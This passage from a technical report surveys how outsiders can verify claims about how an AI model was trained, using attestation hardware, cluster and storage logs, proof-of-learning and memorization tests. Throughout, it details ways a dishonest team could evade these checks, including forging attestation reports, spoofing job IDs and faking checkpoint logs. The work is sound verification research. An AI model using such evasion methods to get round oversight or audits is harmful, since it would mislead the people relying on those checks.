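Hugenroth and colleagues tested the design in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves by building 11 ordinary software projects, including the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, without changing the source code. Starting the protected environment took about 42 seconds. The builds together took 94 minutes, compared with 82 in a sandbox on an unprotected machine. With a stricter sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system, they took 134 minutes. The researchers also modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool that searches for possible attacks. It found attacks only when the verifier skipped certain checks. They assumed in the model that the hardware is trustworthy.

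The design would suit a training job whose commit contains the full launch command and a list of hashes for the data. If the 400 gigabytes of corpus A were in one-gigabyte files, the list would have 400 entries. The approved script would check each file against the list and refuse any that didn't match. To train on the extra documents, the team would have to change the list, the script or the command, any of which would change the source hash. The job couldn't load a modified library from someone's home directory, because the virtual machine starts from the public image.

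The customer would still need someone to read the commit, because attestable builds can use the internet, and an approved script that downloaded finished weights would get a valid report. The sandbox has an option to log all network traffic, which would help an auditor notice a large download. It is unclear how much a sandbox would slow down training, because the experiments included no GPUs. The slowdown might be smaller than it is for compiling, since a compiler constantly reads and writes small files, while a training job spends most of its time on the GPU.

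Not every system has this second barrier. Arko and Asad list an inner sandbox as a longer-term goal for Kettle, so a malicious build script is a greater danger there. Galanou and colleagues instead record events inside the virtual machine as they happen, using programs attached to the Linux kernel. The recording system is part of the measured image, and a verifier can choose which events it needs. During a build, the recording system could log repository addresses and commits. Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, likewise attest to the build environment and then separately to what happens during the build. Such records could reveal an unexpected library or a second script, but someone would have to decide in advance which events to record and which to treat as suspicious.

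### Checking data on the GPU

After files are checked on disk, the script could still add documents in memory before training. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) runs the check closer to the calculation, by hashing datasets and models as they load into GPU memory and comparing the hashes with signed ones from their providers.

Sentry hashes models and datasets on the GPU partly for speed. Hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds by conventional methods. Sentry was up to 269 times faster than a CPU-based method for models and up to 180 times faster for datasets. It also works when data goes directly from storage to the GPU, bypassing the CPU.

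Training jobs usually shuffle their data, which would change an ordinary hash of the whole sequence. One of Sentry's methods, lattice hashing, avoids this by hashing each item separately and adding the results. For two sets of documents with nothing in common,

LtHash(*S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) = LtHash(*S*₁) + LtHash(*S*₂),

where the addition discards anything above a fixed size. In the example, each of the 64 workers could add up the hashes of its own documents, and a recording program could add the 64 totals. If the job had read every document in corpus A exactly once, the result would equal the known total for corpus A. The unapproved documents would change it, whatever order the job read them in.

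Gan and Ghodsi assume that whoever runs the signing and verification is honest. Sentry therefore protects a team from a poisoned dataset, but it doesn't protect a customer from the team, which could remove the check or submit only the approved documents to it. Gan and Ghodsi suggest that trusted execution environments on GPUs could relax this assumption. The customer would then also have to verify the code that passes data to Sentry.

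### SLSA's draft track for build environments

SLSA may eventually standardise some of this. SLSA's *Build Environment track* is a draft with three levels above zero:

- **Level 1** requires signed provenance for the image from which the build environment starts, to detect changes to the image during distribution.
- **Level 2** requires a measurement of the environment when it starts, usually by a virtual security chip that the host provides. This can detect tampering through the build platform's control plane, but customers still have to trust the host.
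- **Level 3** requires trusted hardware to measure the host as well as the environment. In practice, this means running the build in a confidential virtual machine.

The track would help a customer confirm that a training job started in a known environment. It would give no assurance about the training script, because the draft treats software that comes with the image or is installed later as fully trusted. The draft mentions a possible Level 4 with hardware-backed integrity checks during the build. The control plane also remains trusted at Levels 2 and 3, since it verifies the measurements and supplies the build's inputs.

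The draft also fits large training jobs poorly in other ways. It requires a hosted platform and has no rules yet for builds that run directly on physical machines, as many training jobs do. Its section "Considerations for Distributed Builds" contains only the word "TODO". In late November 2026, SLSA still described the track's requirements as "subject to significant change", so a customer can't yet ask for one of these levels as a settled standard.

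### Many GPUs and machines

Most training calculations happen on GPUs, so attesting only the main processor leaves out the hardware that updates the weights. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely available GPU with a confidential mode. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the H100's attestation lets a verifier check that a GPU is genuine and has this mode switched on. It doesn't identify the training data or the calculations, so the customer still depends for those on the software in the virtual machine that sends work to the GPU.

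*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 encrypts its traffic with the main processor, but not its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines attestation reports from Intel TDX and the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the attestation succeeds.

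For existing machines with eight H100s, NVIDIA offers a mode that puts all eight GPUs and the four switches between them into one confidential virtual machine. This mode leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed, but attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches. Intel (2026) provides a service that checks a virtual machine and its GPUs together. So the hardware to attest one of the example's eight machines exists.

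The whole job would need eight such reports, covering 64 GPUs and 32 switches, and the customer would have to know that all eight came from the same job. Otherwise the team could present seven reports from the approved run and one from another job, while the eighth machine trained on something else. The machines could prevent this by exchanging reports before they connect. Each would create an encryption key and include the key's hash in its report, and the others would accept connections only from a machine that had the key and the right measurement. *C8s* (2026), an architecture for Kubernetes, connects machines in roughly this way and includes the GPUs' evidence in each machine's report.

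The connections also have to stay protected during training. PyTorch doesn't encrypt the workers' messages, so someone who controlled the network could in principle alter the updates passing between machines without invalidating any of the eight reports. Encrypting this traffic may slow training, because fast clusters often let GPUs exchange data with network cards without involving the main processor.

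Newer hardware avoids part of the problem by protecting a larger unit. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 main processors in one rack. VentureBeat describes it as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, including the connections between GPUs. The example job would fit in one rack with eight GPUs to spare, but the largest training runs need many racks. The programme of the CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, lists a June talk on NVIDIA's solution for several machines. Its description still calls it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

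Teams with older GPUs can instead use the method in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). A trusted program on the main processor keeps the model and the optimizer's state, sends the heavy calculations to an untrusted GPU, and repeats a random sample of those calculations to catch false results. This works best against frequent cheating. If the program rechecked 1% of the example's 25,000 steps and the GPU falsified 500 of them, it would almost certainly catch at least one. The extra documents fill only two and a half batches, so if the GPU substituted them in three steps, the chance of detection would be about 3%.

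### Forged attestations

Everything so far assumes that only a genuine trusted execution environment can produce a valid report. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to the machine can break this assumption. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that still had Intel's fully trusted status, which let them sign any report they wanted. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running work without any protection, by using an attestation from a different computer. AMD's technology was vulnerable to a related attack.

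Comparing measurements does not help against a forger who has the key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, mentions a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still received Intel's highest trust rating. A careful customer would have rejected those measurements, but the forger could just as easily have entered the correct ones. In the example, the team could use unprotected machines to train on the extra documents, then sign a report that named the approved image, the approved commit and the hash of the resulting weights, and the report would pass every check.

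In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirmed that it considers physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of its protection. AMD takes the same position, and Atlas, Kettle and SLSA's draft also exclude physical attacks. This exclusion is reasonable for a company that rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly worries about hackers or dishonest administrators. But a team that owns its machines has physical access to them, so the argument for trusting records is weakest for this kind of team, where it would be most useful.

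Hugenroth and colleagues point out that anyone tampering with a build must do so while it is running, which limits the opportunities. This holds only if nobody can forge the reports, and with a stolen key, the team could write a false one months after training. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend recording reports in a transparency log, so that customers learn when a type of processor is no longer trustworthy and can reject everything built on it. Developers can then rebuild on newer hardware, which would take an hour or two for the test projects in the paper but another 2,900 GPU-hours for the example team.

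They also propose running the same build on hardware from several manufacturers. If the outputs are identical, the customer needs only one of the manufacturers to be trustworthy. For the example model, three runs would use about 8,700 GPU-hours and have to produce exactly the same weights. Cryptographic proofs of training would avoid the need to trust any manufacturer but require far more computation.

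Chuang and colleagues do not expect an update to fix current Intel processors, because the weakness lies in how the hardware encrypts memory. They suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting reports only from a list of individual processors known to be in safe places. If a team rents its machines, the cloud provider could supply this evidence, and the team would then have to trust the provider's physical security. If a team keeps the machines in its own building, an outsider would need to guard them.

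## Which claims the platform's own records can confirm

An outsider can sometimes check a launcher's record without special hardware, because the scheduler, the cluster's management software and the storage system keep their own records while a job runs, and the team normally can't edit them. The four views differ first on how much those records cover. If they covered everything the launcher writes, the team's ability to falsify the launcher's version would hardly matter.

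The platform knows a value if its own actions produced it, such as the time it started the job. It can verify a value from the tenant if it can compare that value with something it holds or can fetch. SLSA Level 3 also accepts values verified this way. All other values are known only to the tenant. The table classifies the main entries in the example job's record this way.

| Entry | Status | Platform's evidence | What stays open |
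|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted command | Known | Slurm's job records, Kubernetes' audit log | Contents of the files it refers to |
| Start and end times | Known | Slurm or Kubernetes | What the job did in between |
| Machines and GPUs | Known | Slurm's job records, GPU monitoring | What the GPUs calculated |
| Container image | Verifiable | Hash of the image that ran | Code loaded from outside the image |
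| Data objects read | Partly verifiable | Storage logs | Other copies, and how the job used the data |
| Checkpoint digest | Verifiable | Hash of the stored file | How the weights came about |
| Code commit | Verifiable if the platform fetches the code | Repository | Otherwise, whether the job ran that commit |
| Packages | Verifiable if they are in the image | Contents of the image | Packages from other folders |
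| Hyperparameters | Tenant only | At most, the values on the command line | Values the script used |
| Data order | Tenant only | None | Everything |
| Loss | Tenant only | None | Everything |

### Scheduler and cluster records

SchedMD's manual for *sacct*, the command that displays Slurm's job records, lists more than a hundred fields. For the example job, these would include the user, the start and end times, the names of the eight machines and, if administrators have configured Slurm to track GPUs, the allocation of 64 GPUs. Slurm's own programs produce these values.

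Slurm also records the full command that submitted the job. This might just be "sbatch run.sh", with the torchrun command and the data paths inside run.sh. Slurm can keep a copy of that script and of the job's environment variables, but only if administrators have turned on a setting for each. A customer could use the copy of the script to find a second data path that the team left out of its own record. But if run.sh calls another script on a shared disk, the copy shows that script's name and not its contents.

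Some of Slurm's fields contain values that the team chose. The exit code is usually whatever the team's script returned. Slurm has commands for changing a job's comment, "extra" text and derived exit code (the highest exit code of the job's steps) in the database. Only administrators can set AdminComment. The Container field records the path to the requested container but no hash, so it would stay the same if the team replaced the files at that path.

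On a Kubernetes cluster, requests to create or change a job go through a central program called the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, the API server can log who made each request and when, but only if administrators supply a policy file. At the "Metadata" level, the log would record that a member of the team had created a job. The "Request" level would add the job description, including the image, command and arguments. Administrators can have the API server send the log to another service. By default, it then sends events in batches and drops some if they arrive faster than it can process them.

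Confirming which image a job ran takes an extra step, because job descriptions often identify the image by a tag such as "latest", which its owner can later move to a different image. Kubeflow (2026) announced that version 2.2 of Trainer rejects changes to a running job's image field, but the field in the announcement's own example, "my-training:latest", would stay the same if someone moved the tag. Each machine reports the hash of the image it ran as part of the job's status. Kubernetes' sample policy logs status updates without their contents, so a platform that used it would have to save the hash separately or accept only jobs that specify the image by hash.

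Once the platform has the image's hash, it can list the packages in the image. It can verify the code commit just as firmly if it fetches the code itself. If the job instead reads its code from a shared disk, the platform can confirm that the approved commit exists in the repository, but not that the workers ran it.

### Storage logs

Suppose corpus A is stored as 400 one-gigabyte files in Amazon S3, a storage service from Amazon's cloud division AWS. Two kinds of S3 log could show which files the job read.

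Amazon S3's server access logs cost less than CloudTrail logs, but AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that an entry can arrive late, twice or not at all, although AWS rarely loses or duplicates one. CloudTrail, AWS's general audit service, logs reads and writes of individual files only if someone has enabled this, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* recommends CloudTrail for logging this activity. AWS charges for these events, but CloudTrail delivers them about every five minutes, while server access logs arrive within a few hours. Customers can also check by hash or signature that nobody has altered the CloudTrail log files.

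If the team had put its extra documents in a separate file in corpus A's folder, a case that valid Level 3 provenance could miss, either log would probably show 401 file names instead of 400. If the team had added the documents to one of the existing files, the names would match. Server access logs also give each file's size, and 10 million tokens at four bytes each would add 40 megabytes. CloudTrail's entries have no size field. If the team had also deleted 40 megabytes of approved text from the same file, the sizes would match too, and the platform would need a hash of the file to detect the change.

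An unexpected file in the log is strong evidence against the team's claim. A perfect match is only weak evidence for it, because the job could have read the extra documents from another bucket, or from a local disk where an earlier job had put them. The bucket's owner controls its logging, so these logs are of little use against the team if the team owns the bucket.

Many Slurm clusters keep training data on a shared file system, where monitoring may be much coarser. *Jobstats* (Plazonic, Halverson and Comi, 2023) describes the monitoring system for Princeton University's clusters. It tracks file system traffic for a whole machine or the whole cluster, without file names. The extra documents would add only 0.01% to the amount the job reads, and a single restart that made the workers reread some data could easily add more.

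The platform can verify a checkpoint more directly, by hashing the stored file and comparing the hash with the one in the team's record. If the team converts the weights to another format before publishing them, the hash changes, and the platform would also have to run the conversion to verify the published weights.

### Linking the records to one job

Each of these systems identifies jobs in its own way. To combine their records, the platform has to match a Slurm job with its GPU measurements and stored checkpoint.

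The job number is the obvious link between a job's provenance and the platform's own records. Slurm passes it to the team's script in an environment variable called SLURM_JOB_ID, as listed in *Output environment variables in SLURM*, from the Spanish research institute ITER. *SLURM Environment Variables*, from Michigan State University's ICER, says the variable exists only in the environment that Slurm creates when the script runs. The script can therefore change the variable before it starts any other program.

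The team could use this to pass off another job's records as those of the real run. Suppose job 5001 was an earlier run with the approved command, which took 46 hours on 64 GPUs and produced a model the team discarded. Job 5002 trains on the extra documents. If its script sets SLURM_JOB_ID to 5001, the recording program writes 5001 next to the hash of the new weights. A customer who looked up job 5001 on the platform would find genuine records with the approved command and a plausible duration. The platform could detect the swap by checking whether the checkpoint file is dated after job 5001 ended.

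Job numbers can also be ambiguous without any dishonesty. Slurm restarts its numbering after it reaches a maximum, and a requeued job keeps its number. According to SchedMD, sacct by default shows only the most recent record for a number. Slurm also gives each run a unique identifier, the SLUID, which changes after a restart, so it is a better link to a specific run than the job number.

A reliable link between a process and its job has to come from outside the job. Slurm can put each job's processes in a cgroup (a group that the Linux kernel uses to limit and measure resources) whose name includes the job number. A platform program can look up which cgroup a process belongs to without relying on information from the process.

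GPUs need a similar arrangement because, as NVIDIA notes, continuous GPU monitoring has no information about where one job ends and the next begins. Princeton University's *GPU Job Statistics* describes how a platform script writes the job number and user ID to a file for each GPU when a job starts. The monitoring program reads these files, so the link between GPU and job doesn't depend on the training script. When the job finishes, another platform script stores a summary in AdminComment, which the team can't change.

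This link can still fail by accident. Linux and NVIDIA's tools may number the same GPUs differently, and in one of Princeton's examples, GPU 0 in one is GPU 2 in the other. With the wrong configuration, measurements from one job's GPU end up under another job. This wouldn't affect the example job, because it has all eight GPUs on each machine. Administrators also have to set up the link themselves, according to a reply to *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job?* (Maret, 2024), a question on Slurm's mailing list.

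The credentials a job uses to read and write files can link it to storage records. In AWS's Kubernetes service, AWS can tag a pod's temporary credentials with the cluster, the pod's name and its unique identifier. CloudTrail's entry for a file includes the access key, which an investigator can use to find the earlier event in which AWS issued that key. The security company Mitiga demonstrates this lookup for a related type of credential.

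But the team could copy the pod's credentials and use them to upload weights trained on other machines, unless administrators had restricted where those credentials work. AWS also warns that containers are not a security boundary. The link therefore shows only that the checkpoint was written with the pod's credentials, probably by the job.

### Checking the claim against the computing time

The platform's records can also be used to test a claim about training that the records don't mention directly. The example run takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, at six per parameter per token. In the 16-bit number format that most training uses, an H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second, so 64 of them can perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, the run would take about 66,000 seconds, or 18 hours, which is the minimum time. Real jobs never reach the peak rate. At 40% of it, the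 run takes about 46 hours.

Suppose Slurm's records show that the job had its 64 GPUs for only 10 hours. Even at peak speed, the GPUs could have done only 54% of the work, so the job can't have trained this model from scratch as the team describes. A time limit can lead to the same conclusion. In one Kubeflow example, Trainer stops a job after 8 hours and marks it as failed.

Before accusing anyone, the customer has to check whether the team split the training across several jobs, in which case their times should be added together. The customer also has to check whether the team used an 8-bit format, which doubles the H100's peak and cuts the minimum to about 9 hours. A 10-hour run would then be theoretically possible, though it would need to sustain 92% of the peak, far more than real training jobs achieve.

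A 46-hour allocation is consistent with the team's claim, but the GPUs could also have been idle for half the time, or done meaningless calculations while the script copied another developer's weights. GPU monitoring can rule out idling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 64 of them use up to about 2,060 kilowatt-hours in 46 hours, and a total of 200 kilowatt-hours would suggest they did very little. But meaningless calculations could use as much power as training.

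Computing time can't reveal the unapproved documents. They add about 17 seconds to a 46-hour run, or no time if they replace approved text. Plazonic and colleagues collect measurements every 30 seconds, so the job could process all of these documents between two measurements. Even a measurement taken while it processed them would show nothing unusual, because approved and unapproved text put the same load on a GPU.

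### Progress reports from inside the job

Hyperparameters, data order and loss exist only inside the team's program, but some platforms now display a few of them. Kubeflow's *TrainJob Progress and Training Metrics* describes a feature that lets a training script send the platform its progress, estimated time remaining and metrics such as loss, which the platform stores in the job's official status. The feature is new in Trainer 2.2 and off by default. Recent versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library send these reports automatically, and Red Hat shows them in a dashboard.

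Each report comes with a token that identifies the job, so another job can't easily send false reports in its name. But the platform doesn't check the numbers, and the job also supplies the time of the last update. Kubeflow includes a short sample program that reports 45% progress, a loss of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.92, all typed in as placeholders for real values, and a job that had trained nothing could send the same report.

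This is fine for a team that wants to follow its own run without searching logs. It would be a problem if a provenance program copied the whole status into a record and signed it, because the loss would still be the team's own claim, even though the program read it from the platform.

The AIBoMGen service can record settings and metrics itself, because it runs its own training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that training frameworks could in future offer standard interfaces for outside tools to monitor training. A dishonest team could modify such an interface, however, unless the platform also controlled the copy of the framework that ran.

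### A record that says who vouches for each entry

A label on each entry would show customers which entries the platform has confirmed. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) presents k8s-aibom, a Google tool that labels its entries in a similar way. It finds AI software on a Kubernetes cluster from container images, environment variables and command-line arguments. It labels an entry "declared" if a developer wrote it explicitly in the configuration, "inferred" if the tool worked it out, and "unresolved" if the details are uncertain.

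The tool is meant to find AI software that nobody has registered, and an explicit setting is good evidence for that purpose. It is weaker evidence when the team is dishonest. If the command includes an argument that names corpus A, the entry counts as declared, even though the team's script could ignore the argument. The tool can also save its records in storage where they can't be overwritten, but this would preserve a false argument too.

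Koch adds a fourth label, "verified". A training record also needs a label for what the platform did itself, here called "observed". The next table shows such a record for the example job, on a cluster where code and data are on a shared disk and nobody logs which files a job reads. The record consists of two attestations with the same subject digest, one from the platform and one from the team. SLSA recommends that package registries support several attestations for one artifact, so splitting the record this way fits the standard.

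| Signed by | Entry | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Final checkpoint | Hash of the stored file | Verified |
| Platform | Command | "sbatch run.sh", with a copy of the script | Observed |
| Platform | Time and hardware | 46 hours, 8 machines, 64 H100s | Observed |
| Platform | Container image | Hash of the image | Verified |
| Platform | Code that ran | None | Unresolved |
| Platform | Data files read | None | Unresolved |
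| Team | Code commit | The approved commit | Declared |
| Team | Training data | Corpus A only | Declared |
| Team | Settings | 25,000 steps, learning rate, random seed | Declared |
| Team | Final loss | The value in the team's log | Declared |

The customer can see that only the team vouches for the training data. Without the two "unresolved" entries, the customer might assume that the platform had checked the data and found nothing wrong.

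Koch's rule about what each source may establish can then be applied to a whole claim. If a claim *c* requires the properties Req(*c*), the pieces of evidence *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on are sufficient only if

Req(*c*) ⊆ TrustedProps(*e*₁) ∪ TrustedProps(*e*₂) ∪ …,

where TrustedProps(*e*) contains the properties that *e* asserts and that its source is allowed to establish. The claim "this job ran for 46 hours on 64 H100s and trained only on corpus A" requires evidence about time, hardware and data. Slurm can supply the first two. If the customer doesn't accept the team as a source for the third, the claim fails, although a shorter claim about time and hardware would pass.

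Koch also rejects a claim if any of its evidence contradicts it, even if the rest agrees. If the platform's copy of run.sh contained a second data path, the customer should reject the team's statement about corpus A, even if every other entry matched.

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a launcher's record real clusters can confirm. Of the eleven entries in the first table, the platform already has three and could verify up to five more, one of them only partly. Verifying those five requires image hashes, storage logs and fetched code that many clusters may not have. Researchers could measure this by trying to confirm each entry for finished jobs from several clusters using only the platform's records, first with the existing settings and then with every useful log turned on. They would also need to plant false entries, including small ones like the example's extra documents, because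 a cluster could confirm eight of the eleven entries and still miss the only false one.

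## Whether training claims can be checked by repeating or testing the work

The platform's records contain nothing about the example job's data order and very little about its hyperparameters. Because both affect the final weights, someone with enough computing power could test the team's statements about them by repeating part of the training. The four views differ on this point too. A record that the team could have falsified may still be useful if an outsider can check it.

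Launchers and frameworks record much of what an outsider would need to repeat a run. To continue from a Megatron checkpoint and get the same result, an auditor needs the arguments, the random state, the library versions, the number of workers and the way the job split the model between them. If the team falsifies one of these, the repeat will probably end with different weights. A repeat doesn't test entries that don't affect the calculation, such as the run identifier or the machine names.

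### The log as a commitment

Repeating the whole run would take another 2,900 GPU-hours, so an auditor would normally repeat only a sample. Suppose the team saves a checkpoint every 250 steps, which divides the run into 100 segments of about 28 minutes each. For each segment, the log contains the hashes of the checkpoints at its start and end, the random seed, the settings, and the hashes of all the documents in the order the job read them. The team also has to keep the full checkpoints, which take up about 84 gigabytes each with the optimizer state, or 8.4 terabytes for the whole run.

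The team must publish the checkpoint hashes before it knows which segments the auditor will repeat. Otherwise, it could wait for the auditor to choose segment 37, train that segment again on approved documents, and hand over the new checkpoint as if it came from the original run. Publishing a hash first and revealing the file later is called a commitment. The team can publish one hash instead of all of them by combining them in a Merkle tree, which hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. It can later reveal a single checkpoint and prove that the published hash covered it.

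The log also needs a fixed beginning and end. The first checkpoint should contain random weights that anyone can recalculate from the seed, and the last should have the hash of the released model. In SLSA's notation, the team ran *P′* and wants a log that leads from *P* to *h*(*Y*). That log must contain at least one false segment, where the stated data and settings do not lead from one checkpoint to the next, and the auditor has to find it.

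A false hash also creates a false segment, so it matters little that the team's own program calculates the hashes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) similarly assumes that the trainer controls the script, data pipeline, memory and storage. Under its design, a verifier has to trust only a few hashing steps that take little compute.

### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced logs of this kind, partly to settle disputes over stolen models. The real developer could produce a log of the training, and a thief would have to spend at least as much computing power to forge one. The verifier loads the logged weights *W*<sub>t</sub>, repeats the next *k* steps, and accepts the segment if

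*d*(*W′*<sub>t+k</sub>, *W*<sub>t+k</sub>) ≤ *δ*,

where *W′*<sub>t+k</sub> is the verifier's result, *W*<sub>t+k</sub> is the next logged checkpoint, *d* measures the distance between them, and *δ* is a tolerance for small differences between computers. Under the formal definition in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a log is valid only if every segment passes. To save time, however, Jia and colleagues proposed repeating only the largest updates in each pass through the data, because they expected forged logs to contain large jumps.

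They also required the starting weights to pass a statistical test for randomness, or the developer to supply another log covering the training that produced those weights. This would expose a team that loaded another developer's nearly finished model and trained it for one step, since the team would have no log of the earlier steps.

The first attack appeared within months. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) altered training examples so that they seemed to produce weights chosen in advance, and reported producing valid logs with much less computation than training. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the scheme's inventors, could not get one version of this attack to work. Another version worked only if the attacker could choose a long interval between checkpoints,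 but the verifier normally sets that interval.

Fang and colleagues then found two simpler attacks. In one, a thief makes up starting weights, draws a straight line from them to the stolen weights, and places many checkpoints along it, each well within *δ* of the next. The thief then logs a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights hardly move, so they end up within *δ* of the next checkpoint. The attack takes almost no computation, and in tests with two image models it worked even against a verifier who repeated every segment.

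The other attack exploits how the verifier chooses which segments to repeat. The thief carries out five genuine updates in each pass, with a learning rate high enough to make them the largest, and invents the rest. A verifier who repeats the five largest updates finds nothing wrong.

Random selection after a commitment largely deals with the second attack. Against the first, Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If *g* is the logged update and *g′* the repeated one, the verifier accepts the segment only if

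‖*g* − *g′*‖ < *α* · min(‖*g*‖, ‖*g′*‖).

With *α* = 1, this rule stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove it was the best possible. The example team would face a further obstacle, because a log with a learning rate near zero would not match the schedule set in its approved commit. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed attack-resistant proof-of-learning as unsolved.

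### Why honest repeats differ

The tolerance is necessary because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the result. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If someone adds the two 0.4s first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs add up millions of numbers in parallel, and different types of GPU add them in different orders because their memory delays and number of processing units differ. The resulting differences start in the last digits and grow because each training step builds on the one before.

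Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but not across three types, even with the same software and seed. To fix this, they calculated in 64-bit precision and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which usually discards the digits that differ. Occasionally, two GPUs' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one rounds up and the other down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

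With this method, all three types of GPU produced exactly the same weights, and hence the same hashes. The comparison therefore needs no tolerance for numerical differences, within which an attacker could hide changes. The auditor repeats the whole run and compares a single combined hash with the trainer's. If the hashes differ, a binary search finds the first disputed segment, in about seven comparisons for 100 segments. A judge then has to repeat only that segment.

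Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The example run would probably slow down much more, because it normally uses 16-bit numbers. An H100's peak speed in full 32-bit or 64-bit precision is about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak, so the minimum time for the run would rise from 18 hours to about 11 days.

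Storage would also be a problem. The rounding log for GPT-2 was about 20 megabytes per step of 512 tokens. If it grew in proportion to the number of tokens, the log for 100 billion tokens would be about 4 petabytes, without allowing for the larger model. The auditor used only a tiny fraction of the entries, so better predictions of where GPUs will disagree could make the log much smaller. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. The example's 64 workers also add up their updates across machines, which is another source of differences.

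In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead keep a tolerance but measure it more carefully. Their system is for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model. They first repeat honest training on different GPUs and record how much the gradients, which determine each update, normally differ. They compare the whole distribution of differences because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights. The provider then trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, and a committee repeats randomly chosen intervals.

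The system detected every tested instance of dropped data, outdated updates, reduced precision and altered data. In another test, an attacker who knew the limits and stayed just inside them never managed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The same attack got past proof-of-learning and two other earlier methods in at least one setting each. On Qwen3, a language model, the system added 14.3% to the computation. The committee could use intervals of 2,000 steps, so the provider had to store far fewer checkpoints.

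Su and colleagues do not try to detect changes too small to show up in the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the stored optimizer state. Their method also assumes that most committee members are honest and that the members can see the training data. In the example, the team would have to show corpus A to an auditor the customer trusts.

### How many segments to repeat

Suppose that *m* of the log's *N* segments are false and that the auditor repeats *k*, chosen at random. If a repeat always exposes a false segment, the chance of finding at least one is

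1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *k* choices fall on honest segments. With one false segment, the formula reduces to *k*/*N*, so 20 repeats out of 100 find it 20% of the time.

| Segments repeated, out of 100 | GPU-hours | 1 false segment | 3 false segments | 10 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
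| 5 | 145 | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| 20 | 580 | 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 50 | 1,450 | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

As with rechecking a GPU's calculations, sampling works best against frequent cheating. A copied model with invented checkpoints would have dozens of false segments, and repeating five segments would almost certainly find one. But the team could put all the unapproved documents in a single segment, which the repeats might miss.

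Even a 20% chance of being caught could deter a team with something to lose. If being caught meant losing ten times what the team would gain by cheating, the expected loss would be twice the gain. Su and colleagues' system applies this idea by requiring the provider to pay a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit.

The team could instead spread the documents evenly over the run. Any segment the auditor repeated would then be false, but only about 100,000 of its billion tokens, or 0.01%, would be unapproved, compared with 1% if all the documents were in one segment. An exact repeat would expose even one changed document because the hashes would differ, but a repeat with a tolerance might not. The team can therefore make a larger change in one segment, which the auditor will probably not sample, or a tiny change in every segment, which the tolerance may hide.

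### Testing what the model remembers

Proof-of-learning was mainly designed to stop thieves who want to avoid the cost of training. The example team has already paid for the training and wants to hide what data it used, so it might spend even more on a convincing forgery. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this harder problem.

Their first tool prevents the team from inventing a dataset to fit an existing model. The team has to calculate its random seed from the data:

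*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*<sub>a</sub>) ∘ *s*<sub>rand</sub>),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*<sub>a</sub> are the documents, ∘ joins the values together, and *s*<sub>rand</sub> is a number the team chooses so that it can run several experiments. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the team later removes one document from its account, the seed changes, and with it the entire order. The saved checkpoints would then fit the new order no better than a random one.

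The second tool tests that fit without any retraining. Models predict documents they have just seen slightly better than similar documents they haven't seen, and the effect fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on document *d*,

both for the checkpoint *W*. If the log is honest, *M* should jump at the first checkpoint after the segment that contained *d*. The auditor can test this on 1% of the documents. By their estimate, their new tests cost about 1.3% as much as training, or 38 GPU-hours for the example run.

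The researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, and also examined published checkpoints of open language models from the Pythia family with up to a billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training. The tests detected fake checkpoints interpolated linearly between two models, because these showed no memorization of the documents supposedly used to train them. They also detected a log that joined two separate runs. A segment in which the team had secretly skipped 5% of the data gave a different result from an honest segment.

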